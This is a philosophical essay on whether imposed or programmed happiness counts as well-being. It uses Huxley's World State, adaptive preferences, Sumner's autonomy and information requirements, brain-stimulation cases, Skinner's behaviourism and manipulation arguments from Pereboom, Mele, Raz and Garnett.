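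Baber's argument depends on separating desire from preference. A desire, in the sense Baber thinks Nussbaum has in mind, is a felt yearning. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, given the relevant information, and a person can have it without feeling anything. The first choice of Baber's fox is to have the grapes, his second is to go without them and feel no frustration, and his last is to go without them and feel frustrated. He can't get the grapes, so he settles for his second choice by talking himself out of his yearning. But he jumps for the grapes as soon as they come within reach, which shows that he preferred having them all along.

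Baber treats two of Nussbaum's subjects in the same way. Jayamma hauled bricks at a kiln for very low wages and didn't waste energy on resentment, because she had good reason to think nothing better was available. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her, because she believed she would otherwise be on the street. She left him when her family unexpectedly took her back. Nussbaum also described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who began to demand clean water only after a government programme had raised their expectations. Baber doesn't find it credible that these women used to prefer dirty water. Protesting became worth their while once they learnt that they could get clean water.

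Vasanti is the best evidence for this view because she left. Baber complains that Nussbaum speculates about what Jayamma was thinking, but the claim that Jayamma would have eagerly taken a better job is also speculation, though more likely to be true. Baber's use of survey data is weaker. In Nigeria, the share of women who said that a husband may be justified in beating his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39% to 10% over a similar period. Baber suggests that many of the women who said yes were reporting the local rules, the only ones they knew, rather than expressing a preference. That may be so, but a real change in what women valued would have produced the same decline.

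Baber's distinction also divides policy B into two policies. The controller might remove only the woman's yearning for clean water, a school, better pay and the sea. She would still choose them if someone offered them, so on Baber's view she still has four unsatisfied preferences, and policy A is better for her. Or the controller might also remove her disposition to choose them. Then she would turn down the clean water or accept it indifferently, and Baber's argument would no longer give us a reason to provide it.

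Baber accepts that changes this deep happen but thinks they are rare. During a bank robbery in Stockholm in 1973, several employees became attached to the men who were holding them hostage. Unlike Vasanti, who took a way out when she found one, the hostages did not want to be rescued. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the Swedish prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers. She later said that in such a situation all your values change in some way.

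Huxley's citizens have more in common with the hostages. When the Savage throws a hospital's soma ration out of a window and tells the Delta staff that he has come to free them, they charge at him. This is an imperfect test, because he is taking away their drug and offering little in its place. Baber may well be right about Andhra Pradesh, but the same reasoning does not apply to people who would reject the alternative even if they understood it.

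### Is adaptation the problem?

Even when preferences do adapt, the change is not always bad. In Zinke's examples, Ann longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that singing lessons won't fix. Her parents would do well to interest her in painting or sport. Later, she and her fiancé can afford only one honeymoon. He wants the sea, she wants the mountains, and neither wants to go alone, so one of them will have to change preference if both are to be satisfied.

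These cases suggest a principle that Zinke considers, which is to satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only where satisfying them is impossible. This principle favors policy A over policy B as long as the controller can afford pipes and schools. But Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian could justify it. If only satisfaction has value, there is no reason to try the actual preferences first. The reasons that come to mind, such as respect for a person's autonomy, are about something other than satisfaction.

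Zinke also mentions Donald Bruckner's notion of a "reflectively endorsed" change of preference. A pianist who loses the use of a hand and comes to love teaching has adapted to her options. If she thinks it over and approves of what she now wants, it would be odd to call her preference irrational or not worth pursuing. Reflective endorsement is a reasonable way to distinguish the pianist from the fox, but it is less useful against a controller, who can condition people to approve of their wants just as Parfit's controller could make the addict glad of her addiction.

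Dorsey, in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. This view is appealing. Two women might be content with the same miserable wage at the brick kiln, one because she has given up hope of better pay and the other because she has never cared about money. If the wage is bad for one of them, it is probably bad for both. The pianist's preference is also adaptive, but it isn't bad for her.

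The Deltas are another reason to think Dorsey is right. Whatever is wrong with their hatred of roses, it is not an adaptive preference, because they did not acquire it by giving up on something they thought they couldn't have. The babies in the nursery had no beliefs about what they could get, and roses were available to anyone who wanted them.

### Before and after the change

Suppose the controller goes ahead with policy C. The woman in the town would have fought it beforehand. Now she listens to the clock strike noon with deep satisfaction, and she would fight anyone who tried to change her back. Both of her opinions are sincere, so a desire theorist has to say whether her earlier or later wants determine how well off she is.

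Heathwood gives a version of this problem in which the person has a choice. An eccentric billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you. If you accept, you can never see your present friends or family again. You would also get a drug that gradually makes you want everything in your new life and stop missing the old one. Your present life is fine but leaves some of your desires unfulfilled, and the new one would satisfy far more of the desires you come to have.

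Heathwood holds that each life should be judged by the wants the person has in that life, an approach the philosopher Eden Lin calls Same World Subjectivism. On this view you would be better off with the billionaire's offer. Heathwood accepts that conclusion but would still turn the offer down, and doubts that refusing would be irrational. By contrast, the forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues that taking a similar pill could be worse for a happy person who prefers to honour her present goals and loved ones, even though it would satisfy more of her desires over her lifetime.

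Heathwood's approach implies that people whom a controller has already changed are well off if their wants are well supplied. Changing them back may also be a mistake. By the subtraction rule, the woman in the town scores 10 after policy C, and restoring her old wants and circumstances would lower her score to 2.

The alternative is to judge by the wants people had before the change. *The Desire Machine*, a paper about a device that makes its users want everything that actually happens, explains why this is too conservative. People tend to work for what they want, so when they stop wanting something, it usually becomes less likely to happen. Judged by our earlier wants, almost every change in what we want is therefore a mistake, and we should never have given up what we wanted as children. Heathwood adds that if we always judge by a person's actual wants, the billionaire's new life is worse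 than the old one for those who decline it and better for those who accept. Judging by earlier wants also implies that the woman in the town is doing terribly, because none of her original wants are met, and that the remedy is to mend a roof she no longer cares about. This approach can't be applied to the Deltas, whose conditioning began before they had any wants.

A desire theorist could also say that becoming someone else may have been bad for the woman as she was, but that the things she now wants are good for the woman she has become. On this view, the theorist can condemn policy C in advance and still insist that somebody keep the clock running once the policy has been carried out. This is probably the most humane thing a desire theorist can say about people who have already been through it. But it gives a controller a reason to act fast, because as soon as the change is complete, the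 people's present interests favor keeping what the controller has put in place.

Perhaps it matters how the change happens. Some philosophers hold that it is rational to change one's desires if the change makes them more coherent, and the new desires from the machine would not be a coherent extension of the old. *The Desire Machine* raises several difficulties for this answer. An adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of the ones she had at five, and nobody thinks she went wrong by growing up. Coherence is also easy to come by. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his others. And if coherence explains only why one should not enter the machine, a person who has spent her whole life inside still has more well-being than the rest of us. Likewise, it could count against changing adults' desires this way but would give no reason to think that the Deltas, whose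 desires are coherent, are badly off.

The paper proposes that desires can be more or less fitting, as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. A satisfied desire contributes more to well-being the more desirable its object is. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the woman's original wants has a weight of 1 and each of her new ones a weight of 0.1. Policy A then gives her 8 points for the wants it meets, policy B gives her 6, and policy C gives her 1. On this view a changed population can be badly off now, however contented it is, and changing people back could benefit them even though they would resist it. But this is a problem for desire theory, because the view relies on a standard that does not depend on what people actually want. That brings it close to an objective list, and it requires someone to judge how much the objects of desire, such as a ringing clock, are worth.

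The proposal allows what is desirable to depend on the kind of creature that wants it. Dog food, for instance, is a fitting thing for a dog to want, but not for its owner. A controller who can change only people's wants gains little from this. But the Hatchery can also change people's capacities. It deprives an Epsilon's brain of oxygen, and his few wants may then be perfectly fitting for him.

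## Does happiness have to be a person's own to count?

Even if an Epsilon's few wants suit him, they may not be his own. Sumner builds on this kind of objection in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). In his theory of authentic happiness, he tries to explain, without telling anyone what to value, why a contented slave is not well off.

### Sumner's theory

Sumner starts with satisfaction, either with one's life or with parts of it. Mathison (2018) explains in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* that this involves both judging that one's life is going well and feeling that it is. Sumner thinks satisfaction is a better guide than pleasure because of cases like Sigmund Freud's. While dying of cancer, Freud took nothing stronger than aspirin because other drugs stopped him from thinking clearly. A hedonist who counts only sensations has to say that Freud made a mistake. Sumner would rather go by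 Freud's own view of his life.

But people can be wrong about their lives. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, retells the standard example of a businessman who dies believing that his family loves him and his town respects him. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, and his partner was embezzling from the firm. Sumner therefore adds an information requirement. Satisfaction counts as well-being only if the person knows enough about the parts of her life that matter to her that no further facts would change her assessment. She decides how much each fact matters. If the businessman would still have called it a great life after learning the truth, then he was well off. Sumner takes the same view of his own youth, when he believed in God. He later stopped believing, but he doesn't think the happiness of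 those years was worth any less.

The autonomy requirement covers people who may have their facts right but judge their lives by standards that others gave them. Sumner takes his examples, such as hopeless beggars and dominated housewives, from Sen. He objects that "they have never had the opportunity to form their own values at all", not that their values are mistaken. If indoctrination or exploitation produced their standards, their satisfaction does not show how their lives are going by standards of their own. Nobody can waive this requirement. The businessman is free not to care about being deceived, but a woman indoctrinated from childhood who says she doesn't mind is relying on the very values that are in doubt.

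### Lenina, Henry and the Epsilons

The information requirement is almost useless against a thorough controller. It discounts a citizen's happiness only if knowing the facts would change his view of his life, and the Hatchery has made sure that it would not. Henry Foster already knows about his conditioning, and Lenina would probably take the news just as calmly. That leaves the autonomy requirement as nearly the only ground for discounting their happiness. *Preference adaptation and human enhancement* (2013) describes Huxley's citizens as losing autonomy in exchange for a possible gain in happiness. Sumner makes the stronger claim that happiness without autonomy does not count as well-being at all.

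The Epsilons are a harder case for Sumner. Petersen points out that Sumner applies the two requirements only to those capable of meeting them, because he wants to allow that babies and animals can be well off. Everyone else needs only the capacity to enjoy and suffer. A brain-damaged Epsilon may belong in this group. If so, his cheerful hours add to his well-being while Lenina's don't add to hers, and a controller could increase well-being by damaging more people's brains.

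Sumner might reply that the Epsilon would have been capable of autonomy if nobody had slowed the pump. But someone who suffered the same damage in an accident at birth would also have been capable of autonomy without it, and it would be harsh to say that her enjoyment doesn't benefit her.

### Imposed misery

Requirements that stop some happiness from counting may also stop some misery from counting. In Petersen's example, a man points a gun at your head, says he will kill you when he reaches ten, and starts counting. At ten he walks away. The gun was a toy, and if you had known this you would have run. Your terror rested on a false belief about something that mattered to you, so the information requirement implies that those ten seconds were not bad for you. Petersen finds this unconvincing, and it is hard to disagree.

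Mathison raises a parallel problem about autonomy. George was an optimist until he joined a cult, whose leader taught him that life is nasty and that the world is about to end. He now thinks his life is going terribly. If we discount happiness that comes from indoctrination, it seems that to be consistent we should also discount George's unhappiness and tell him that he is doing better than he thinks. By the same reasoning, we would discount the Deltas' horror of roses.

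The obvious fix is to apply the requirements to happiness but not to unhappiness. Mathison recommends this, and Sumner already accepts that physical pain in the experience machine is as bad as pain outside it. But the fix conflicts with Sumner's reason for requiring information, which is that a deceived person is not assessing her actual life. This is equally true when she is miserable.

The view that imposed happiness counts for nothing has an odd result. Suppose a Delta is cheerful for ninety-nine days and on the hundredth walks into a rose garden and panics. If only his panic counts, the hundred days were bad for him on balance. That can't be right, which suggests that his cheerfulness is worth something.

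### Nothing, or only less?

Sumner told Mathison in conversation that his theory leaves well-being undefined for a person who lacks autonomy, because she has not assessed her life by her own standards and nobody else can do it for her. But he also holds that a complete theory should give a person's level of well-being in any situation. His theory would give no level for most people in the World State, so we could not use it to determine even whether the Deltas would be worse off if Mond cancelled their games.

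Petersen imagines that two of your acquaintances are dying in hospital and you have time to visit only one. The first would be delighted, because he would wrongly think you had come out of affection, but he would disown that delight if he knew the truth. The second knows that you don't like him and would enjoy the visit a little. Sumner is also a welfarist, who thinks well-being is all that matters morally. Together, his views imply that you should ignore the first man's delight altogether.

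Petersen considers a compromise that Sumner mentions, in which inauthentic happiness adds to well-being, but less than authentic happiness does. Sumner would then have to stop treating information and autonomy as necessary for well-being. He would also need a way to decide how much less inauthentic happiness counts. When the happiness rests on false beliefs, he can ask how much the person would mind, but he cannot trust the answer of someone who has been indoctrinated.

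Mathison shows how hard it is to choose a formula for adjusting well-being for indoctrination. If the formula halves every score, a happy victim drops from plus 10 to plus 5, but a miserable one rises from minus 10 to minus 5, which is George's problem again. If it always lowers well-being instead, it goes wrong for a prince whose upbringing gave him such expensive tastes that an ordinary good claret makes him think his life is going terribly. He is surely better off than he thinks. To know whether to adjust someone's well-being up or down, we need some idea of how well off they really are, and Sumner had hoped to do without such a standard.

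Even so, saying that imposed happiness counts for less is a better answer than saying it counts for nothing. If the Deltas' happiness were worth nothing, taking it away painlessly would not harm them.

### How much is up to the person?

Other critics think Sumner leaves too much to the individual. Bognar (2010) distinguishes moderate from extreme forms of subjectivism in *Authentic Happiness* and argues that Sumner's conditions of authenticity commit him to an extreme one. Sumner's information requirement might seem to support this. *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare* (2010) quotes him as saying that how much people's false beliefs should matter to them "is for them to decide". On this view, a man who would not care that his family only pretends to love him is no worse off for the pretence.

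People can also change their minds about how good their past was. Petersen imagines someone who learns that she was deceived for years and decides that those years were worthless. Later her values change, and she decides that the years were good after all, though she has learned no new facts. Sumner does not say which judgment counts.

Sumner could accept all this as a consequence of taking people's own views seriously. He asks who we are to say that the comfort someone finds in a fantasy should count for nothing. That is a decent attitude towards one's neighbours, but in a controlled population the controller can teach people not to care whether they are deceived. Then only the autonomy requirement keeps their happiness from counting.

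The autonomy requirement is the least developed part of Sumner's theory. He does not say what autonomy is and, according to Petersen, expects the implications for well-being to be clear once somebody has worked out the right account. But existing accounts differ on whether people like Henry Foster, who know how others shaped them and approve, are autonomous.

Neera Badhwar, reviewing a book by Daniel Haybron for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that autonomy is needed. A person who has never thought for herself still responds to her life, and that response is as much hers as a free person's would be. The objection has some force, since Lenina's laughter when the aircraft jolts is her own. Sumner's best answer is that the delight is hers but the standard by which she judges her life is not. This answer works only if other people's standards are their own in some way that hers is not,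 and Sumner doesn't explain what that way is.

### Happiness that suits one's nature

Haybron offers another reason why happiness might have to be one's own. In *Happiness, the Self and Human Flourishing* (2008), he argues that happiness is valuable as part of self-fulfilment. People differ in what tends to make them happy, and this emotional nature is part of who they are. Visak and Balcombe, in *The Applicability of the Self-fulfillment Account of Welfare to Nonhuman Animals*, divide his account of well-being into three parts: emotional flourishing, success in the projects that make up a person's identity, and the fulfilment of less personal needs, such as health and bodily pleasure.

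Haybron describes a farmer who thinks farming is a noble occupation but would be much happier running a model railway shop. He knows this and prefers to farm. Sumner and most desire theorists would find it hard to say he has chosen badly for himself, since he is well informed and lives by his own values. Haybron thinks he would be better off in the shop, because farming doesn't suit his emotional nature.

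This gives Haybron a way to criticise the World State without asking where its citizens' values came from. Lenina has been trained to have many lovers and care about none, yet at the start of the novel she has been seeing only Henry for four months, to her friend Fanny's disgust, and she later falls in love with the Savage. Her training seems to fit her emotional nature badly. Haybron also counts people's emotional tendencies, not just their current feelings, as part of their happiness. He describes a man who is cheerful on holiday after his divorce, except that he twice bursts into tears for no apparent reason. Soma may be hiding something similar in Lenina.

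But the World State could fix this by making people who never fall in love. Haybron's theory seems to offer little protection here, because it depends on how well a life fits the person's nature, and if the controller designs both, they will match. The theory may not protect adults either. Haybron thinks that people who learn to see things more optimistically can, in a sense, change themselves, so a person's emotional nature can change during their life. After a thorough enough treatment, Lenina would have a new nature, and casual sex and games might fulfil it completely.

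Haybron also requires that a fulfilled person have information and autonomy, conditions he borrows from Sumner with some changes, and lead a life "with all the richness of an ordinary human life". An Epsilon fails this last condition. Badhwar objects that it relies on an idea of the normal, healthy human being, which Haybron had tried to avoid by grounding well-being in each individual's own nature. The objection seems right, and it matters for the redesigned citizens because the condition that rules out their happiness does not depend on who they are as individuals.

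Badhwar also asks about people who are depressed by nature. Gloomy company and rooms suit them, and some become anxious when antidepressants lift their mood. They would surely be better off with a different nature. If so, changing someone's emotional nature can benefit her, and a controller could claim to be doing that.

### A patient who asked to be happier

A 33-year-old German man once asked his doctor for a small change of this kind. *How happy is too happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses his case, and Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes it in detail. He had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Some years earlier, surgeons had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and the stimulation had helped. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings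 from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being, anxiety and inner tension from 1 to 10 at each setting.

At 1 volt, the patient rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 2 volts, he rated them 3 and 6. At 4 volts, his happiness reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts, the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which left him at roughly normal levels of both and would not drain the battery too quickly.

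The next day the patient felt fine but asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up before he went home, because he wanted to be a little happier in the weeks ahead. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall. The patient gave in. He came back for checkups for a short time and then stopped coming, so nobody knows whether 3 volts was enough.

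Synofzik and his co-authors argue that doctors need not raise stimulation above established therapeutic levels just because a patient asks, since patients don't decide how a pacemaker is set either. A writer in Nautilus replies that few people understand heartbeats, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. The three researchers saw nothing necessarily unethical in using electrical stimulation to make someone happier. They objected because there was no good evidence of a benefit and the treatment is expensive, not because they judged the resulting happiness worthless.

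The ratings are a problem for anyone who measures how well a life is going by reported happiness, because the patient's life was the same at 1 volt as at 4. He knew exactly why he felt better, so Sumner's information requirement gives no reason to discount what he felt. It is harder to tell whether his request was his own. The current may have influenced it, but at 1 volt his anxiety might have influenced it just as much. On Haybron's account, it would matter which setting suited the patient's emotional nature, and it isn't obvious that any of them did.

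Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, suggest that before a patient with a stimulator chooses a further treatment, doctors could ask for his preference twice, once with the device on and once with it off. If the answers agree, doctors can assume that the current did not produce them. Meier and D'Sa also describe a man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator relieved his symptoms but left him unable to make decisions, so that he had to enter a psychiatric hospital. With the device off, he could barely control his movements but could think clearly, and he chose to have it switched on again and live in the hospital. His choice is much more plausibly his own than anything Lenina says about being glad to be a Beta, because he made it while free of the influence and knowing what it would do to him.

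Nobody can run this check on a Delta in *Brave New World*, because his conditioning, unlike soma, doesn't wear off, and there was never an unconditioned adult to ask. The check is also limited for patients. If a patient gives the same answer with the current on and off, the current isn't the source of the preference, but a domineering parent still may be.

Nautilus mentions another patient, an American woman whose case appeared in a medical journal in 1986. Her doctors gave her an electrode for chronic pain and let her control the current. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button, until she had an open sore on her finger. For two years she took no interest in her husband and children. Nobody else was pressing the button, so imposition can hardly be all that was wrong, since the pleasure had crowded out nearly everything else in her life.

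### Four contented people

Perhaps the main trouble in the World State, too, is that its citizens' lives contain so little. In Huxley's novel, where people's values come from and how rich their lives are vary together, so we need to separate the two to test this. Suppose the four people below are equally cheerful and know how they came to have their values.

| | Rich life | Impoverished life |
|---|---|---|
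| **Self-chosen values** | A woman who tried several ways of living and settled on friendship and study | A man who considered his options and decided to count blades of grass |
| **Imposed values** | A woman whom a controller programmed to love friendship and learning, and who has plenty of both | A Delta with his factory, his games and his soma |

A hedonist thinks all four are equally well off. Under Sumner's theory, only the two who chose their values are well off. An objective list theorist is more likely to favour the two women. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, rational activity and the development of one's abilities, and neither the Delta nor the man on the lawn has much of these.

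People often complain that such lists ignore what a person cares about. In *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, Badhwar answers that a list theorist can say people benefit from the goods only if they enjoy or value them. The programmed woman meets this condition because her programming made her love what she has. On this view, the controller may have done more for her than parents do for a reluctant child when they push him through piano lessons.

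Her friends are real and fond of her, and what she knows about the stars is true, so it is hard to believe that her life is going badly. Most people would probably rather be her than the man who freely chose to count grass. If so, the emptiness of the citizens' lives explains much of readers' unease about Huxley's world, and the fact that their happiness was imposed explains less of it than Sumner's theory suggests.

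We may go easy on her programming because we like its results. The two impoverished lives help test this, since we don't much like the results in either. The Delta has certainly been treated worse than the man on the lawn, but it is not clear that the Delta is much worse off.

An objective list theorist can also put autonomy on the list. The programmed woman then lacks a good that the other woman has. How much this matters depends partly on whether lacking autonomy is bad in itself or just the absence of something good. Mathison argues that it is just the absence of something good, which would mean that the programmed woman misses out on one good but still has the rest.

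Badhwar would be stricter. She thinks a worthwhile life requires a disposition to think for oneself about important matters, which she calls autonomy, and a disposition to seek the truth about them. She adds that other people cannot impose these traits and can only set an example, argue for them, and provide conditions in which they are likely to develop. On this view, the programmed woman is not well off unless she thinks for herself.

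A woman who really loves learning will probably read about conditioning sooner or later and wonder whether her friends deserve her loyalty. The controller can prevent this by keeping her away from certain books, as Mond does when he suppresses the biology paper, but her life is then less rich. If he lets her read on, she may come to hold her values for reasons of her own, and it is then harder to call them imposed.

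## What separates programming people from bringing them up?

Nobody chooses their first values. A girl who grows up honest and fond of books probably owes this to her parents and teachers, who began shaping her before she could agree to it. Most people would still say that her values are her own and that a Delta's are not. The psychologist B. F. Skinner doubted that there was any good reason for this distinction.

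### Skinner's challenge

Skinner became famous for training animals. According to a 1971 profile in Time, he could get a hungry pigeon to walk a figure of eight within fifteen minutes by feeding it whenever it turned the right way. He thought that people's genes and their history of rewards and punishments determine what they do, and that belief in an inner self that decides is superstition. If he was right, children whose parents try not to control them are still controlled by other people and by chance.

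Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948) describes a community that plans how it raises its children. Small children there practise self-control with lollipops dusted in sugar, which reveals even a single lick. They may eat the lollipops in the afternoon if they haven't licked them before then. Frazier, the founder, relies on rewards and avoids punishment. Burris, a visiting professor, likes how contented the members are, though their willing submission to the community's Planners and Managers bothers him. He eventually joins the community.

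In the passage that opens *Behavior control and design* (2012), Skinner said that his critics could find only one thing wrong with this community, which was that somebody "planned it that way". They would have held up the same society as a model, he added, if they had found it in some remote place where it had evolved by itself. This argument is strong because people in the two societies would have the same childhoods and characters, and it is hard to see why having a planner should make one group's values less their own.

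Skinner (1971), in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, also argued that feeling free is poor evidence of being free. Writers on liberty had taught people to resist whips and threats, but hardly anyone resists being controlled by rewards. A government can raise the same money through a lottery as through a tax, without the protests. Prisoners who volunteer for risky drug trials in return for shorter sentences may not feel forced, although the state imposed the sentences it is offering to shorten. Skinner also quoted Rousseau's advice that teachers let a child do only what he wants, while making sure he wants only what they want him to do. Skinner thought Rousseau trusted teachers too much. He believed that control is unavoidable and that we should get rid of the kinds that cause harm, whether immediate or delayed. To keep controllers in check, he proposed making them members of the group they control.

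Skinner applied this view to the saying that it is better to be a conscious slave than a happy one. He agreed that the real threat is a system of slavery so well designed that nobody revolts, because slavery exploits the slave and therefore hurts him, which gives him a misery to become conscious of. This is a good reason to worry about lotteries and prison trials, where the harm comes later. But a sufficiently skilled slaveholder could prevent the harm, and then Skinner would have no objection. He complained that the literature of freedom had failed to rescue the happy slave, but his own theory gives a reason to free a slave only if the slave will eventually suffer.

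Some of Skinner's critics objected too broadly. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman told Time that any manipulation of other people's behaviour violates their humanity, even "so perfect an arrangement of society that people do not care to choose". Unless "manipulation" means something narrower than influence, this objection applies to ordinary parenting too. Time had a better objection. Staff at a mental hospital had taught patients to come to dinner promptly by shutting the dining room doors sooner and sooner after the bell. Skinner said that the patients hurried in because they wanted to, but the alternative was to go hungry. Time also asked who decides what counts as a reward or a punishment if a controller can change people without limit. This is a problem for Skinner's test, which counts control as bad if it hurts, because such a controller could change what hurts people.

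Noam Chomsky, writing in The New York Review of Books in December 1971, attacked Skinner's claim that persuasion is just a weak form of control. Skinner had described persuading people as pointing to pleasant consequences. Chomsky replied that if persuasion were only that, shuffling the steps of an argument would not make it less convincing. A doctor's argument against smoking works on a rational patient because the conclusion follows from the evidence. Chomsky concluded that Skinner's main thesis is false if "reinforcement" keeps its laboratory meaning and empty if it covers whatever influences people. He also imagined a concentration camp whose inmates spy on one another and are too frightened to disobey, so that nobody needs punishing, and said that nothing in Skinner's scheme rules it out. This last objection is unfair, because Skinner counted threats among the things that hurt.

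Chomsky's point about persuasion suggests one difference between a teacher and a Hatchery nurse. A teacher who gives reasons lets the child check them and perhaps later use them against her, whereas a siren gives the child nothing to check. But nobody can bring up a two-year-old by argument. Most early upbringing consists of praise, example and habit, so if every influence other than giving reasons counted as programming, nearly every parent would be programming their child.

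### Control that blocks nobody's wishes

In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), the philosopher Robert Kane calls the method of *Walden Two* covert nonconstraining control. Frazier arranges matters beforehand so that people want to do what he intends and never feel thwarted, whereas a robber with a gun makes them act against their wishes. Frazier boasts that his community is the freest place on earth. Kane thinks this is true if freedom means doing what one wants, and infers that there must be a deeper kind of freedom. In his view, this deeper freedom requires a person to be an ultimate source of her own purposes, so earlier causes must not have settled all her choices, especially those in which she is torn between two aims.

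This would help against a controller who leaves nothing to chance, but few controllers need to be that thorough. In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett (2015) points out that a manipulator can succeed without being infallible. Suppose the Hatchery's methods worked on ninety-five Deltas out of a hundred, and which five escaped was pure chance. The other ninety-five would hardly be self-governing just because they might have escaped too.

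Alfred Mele compares two people with the same values, in a story that *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) retells. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is not, though she is thriving in her own way. The dean cannot stand Beth's laziness and hypnotises her into becoming Ann's psychological twin in every relevant respect. Both women now want the same things and approve of wanting them, but it is natural to think that Ann is autonomous and that Beth's autonomy has been badly damaged. If that is right, we cannot tell whether someone is autonomous just by examining her present state of mind. In a later version, *Moral Responsibility* (Mele, 2025) describes an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become so. Manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer overnight, without her consent, and in the morning she acts on them. Most readers will hesitate to blame her.

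These stories may prove less than they seem to. The dean and the manipulators each destroyed a character that someone already had, and we may be reacting to that destruction. We might feel differently about a woman who had always been the way Beth was after hypnosis.

Derk Pereboom's argument in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) does not depend on an earlier character. He describes a Professor Plum, who murders a Ms White for his own advantage. Plum always acts on reasons and endorses his own motives, but the background changes:

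1. Neuroscientists created Plum and steer his reasoning from moment to moment with radio-like equipment.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and then left him alone.
3. His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He grew up in the ordinary way, in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

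Pereboom thinks Plum is not to blame when the neuroscientists steer him. He finds no difference between neighbouring cases that could make Plum responsible in one but not in the next, so he concludes that the ordinary Plum is not to blame either. The argument is about blame, and a person who deserves none might still have values of her own. But it threatens any distinction between programming and upbringing, since those are neighbouring cases.

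Garnett describes two ways to answer arguments of this kind. Philosophers who take the soft line look for a difference between the manipulated person and the rest of us. Those who take the hard line accept that the manipulated person is free and responsible, and try to explain why we are reluctant to say so. Applied to autonomy, the hard line would mean that the Deltas govern their own lives as much as anyone does. Philosophers who find that unbelievable need to say how the Deltas differ from everyone else.

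### Three tests

Sumner made autonomy a condition of well-being but left this question open. Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a person's values are her own, and three of them give conflicting results.

Harry Frankfurt's test concerns what a person now thinks of her own desires. As *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) explains, a desire is her own if she wants to have it, wants it to lead her to act, and has no still higher desire that conflicts with this. How she came to have these desires is irrelevant. Mele quotes Frankfurt's remark that, for moral responsibility, "it really does not matter how he got that way".

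In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), John Christman argues that, roughly, a value is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it when she reflected on how she acquired it. Her reflection must be competent and must not result from distorting influences.

Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person needs the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, and an adequate range of options. He illustrates the need for options with a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. The man has enough food, but he can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later, and when to scratch his ear. Raz also requires independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation.

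These tests can be applied to four cases. A girl goes to an ordinary school and has friends whose families live differently from hers. A boy grows up in a closed sect, where the elders choose his books and his trade, and everyone shuns those who leave. A controller secretly plays recordings to a town's adults while they sleep, until they love factory work they used to dislike, although other jobs remain open to them. A designer creates a woman from scratch to love doing laundry. She has normal intelligence and is completely free to leave.

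| | Frankfurt: present approval | Christman: a history she can accept | Raz: abilities and options |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary schooling** | Usually passes | Usually passes | Passes |
| **Closed sect** | Passes if he is wholehearted | Doubtful, because the elders taught him how to judge them | Fails, for lack of options |
| **Secret conditioning of adults** | Passes once they approve | Fails if they would be angry to find out | Passes, but fails Raz's further condition of independence |
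| **Design before birth** | Passes | Passes if she is glad of how she began | Passes, but her independence is in dispute |

Frankfurt's test detects only incomplete manipulation. Parfit's addict fails it as long as she wishes she had no craving, and so would a factory worker who was ashamed of his new love of the factory. But a controller can get a person through the test by also making her approve of the new desire. Frankfurt also requires a person's desires to fit reasonably well with the rest of her mind, which makes the problem worse because it favors more thorough manipulation. A controller who changes a single desire is likely to leave a conflict behind, while one who changes everything can make it all fit together.

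Christman's test is better at detecting secret conditioning, since people usually resent it when they find out. The controller can avoid that resentment by telling people about the conditioning and also conditioning them not to mind, as the World State has done with Henry Foster. Christman can reply that Foster's calm doesn't count because it comes from the conditioning. But the schoolgirl also judges her upbringing in a way that her upbringing taught her. We can call Foster's reflection distorted and hers sound only if we already know which influences are acceptable, which is what the test was meant to establish. The test can also be too strict. A man might be furious to learn that his mother had bribed him into practising the violin and still love the violin, and it would be odd to conclude that the love wasn't his.

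Raz's first two conditions, abilities and options, are most useful for identifying crude control. The Epsilons lack the abilities, and the boy in the sect lacks the options. A subtler controller can leave every option open but make people want only the one the controller prefers. Someone who has learnt to dread the outside world gains little from being free to leave. Raz's independence condition covers this case, because manipulation subjects one person's will to another's. But we then need an account of manipulation that explains why the nurse's sirens count as manipulation and a mother's bribes count as upbringing.

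### A matter of degree

Garnett offers such an account, on which you lack social autonomy to the extent that you are subject to foreign wills. He regards this as part of what makes a life go badly. Someone who gets you to do something does not subject you to his will if you could understand what he intends and how he means to do it, and would not repudiate it if you knew. Your failure to repudiate it must not itself result from subjection to a foreign will.

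On this account, whether the influence is rational makes little difference. A smoker who hires a hypnotist is not subject to a foreign will, because the hypnotist is doing what he asked. But if a devout woman cares more about keeping her faith than about the evidence, someone who forces her to listen to arguments for atheism does subject her to a foreign will, however good the arguments are. This usefully corrects the idea that giving someone reasons is never an imposition.

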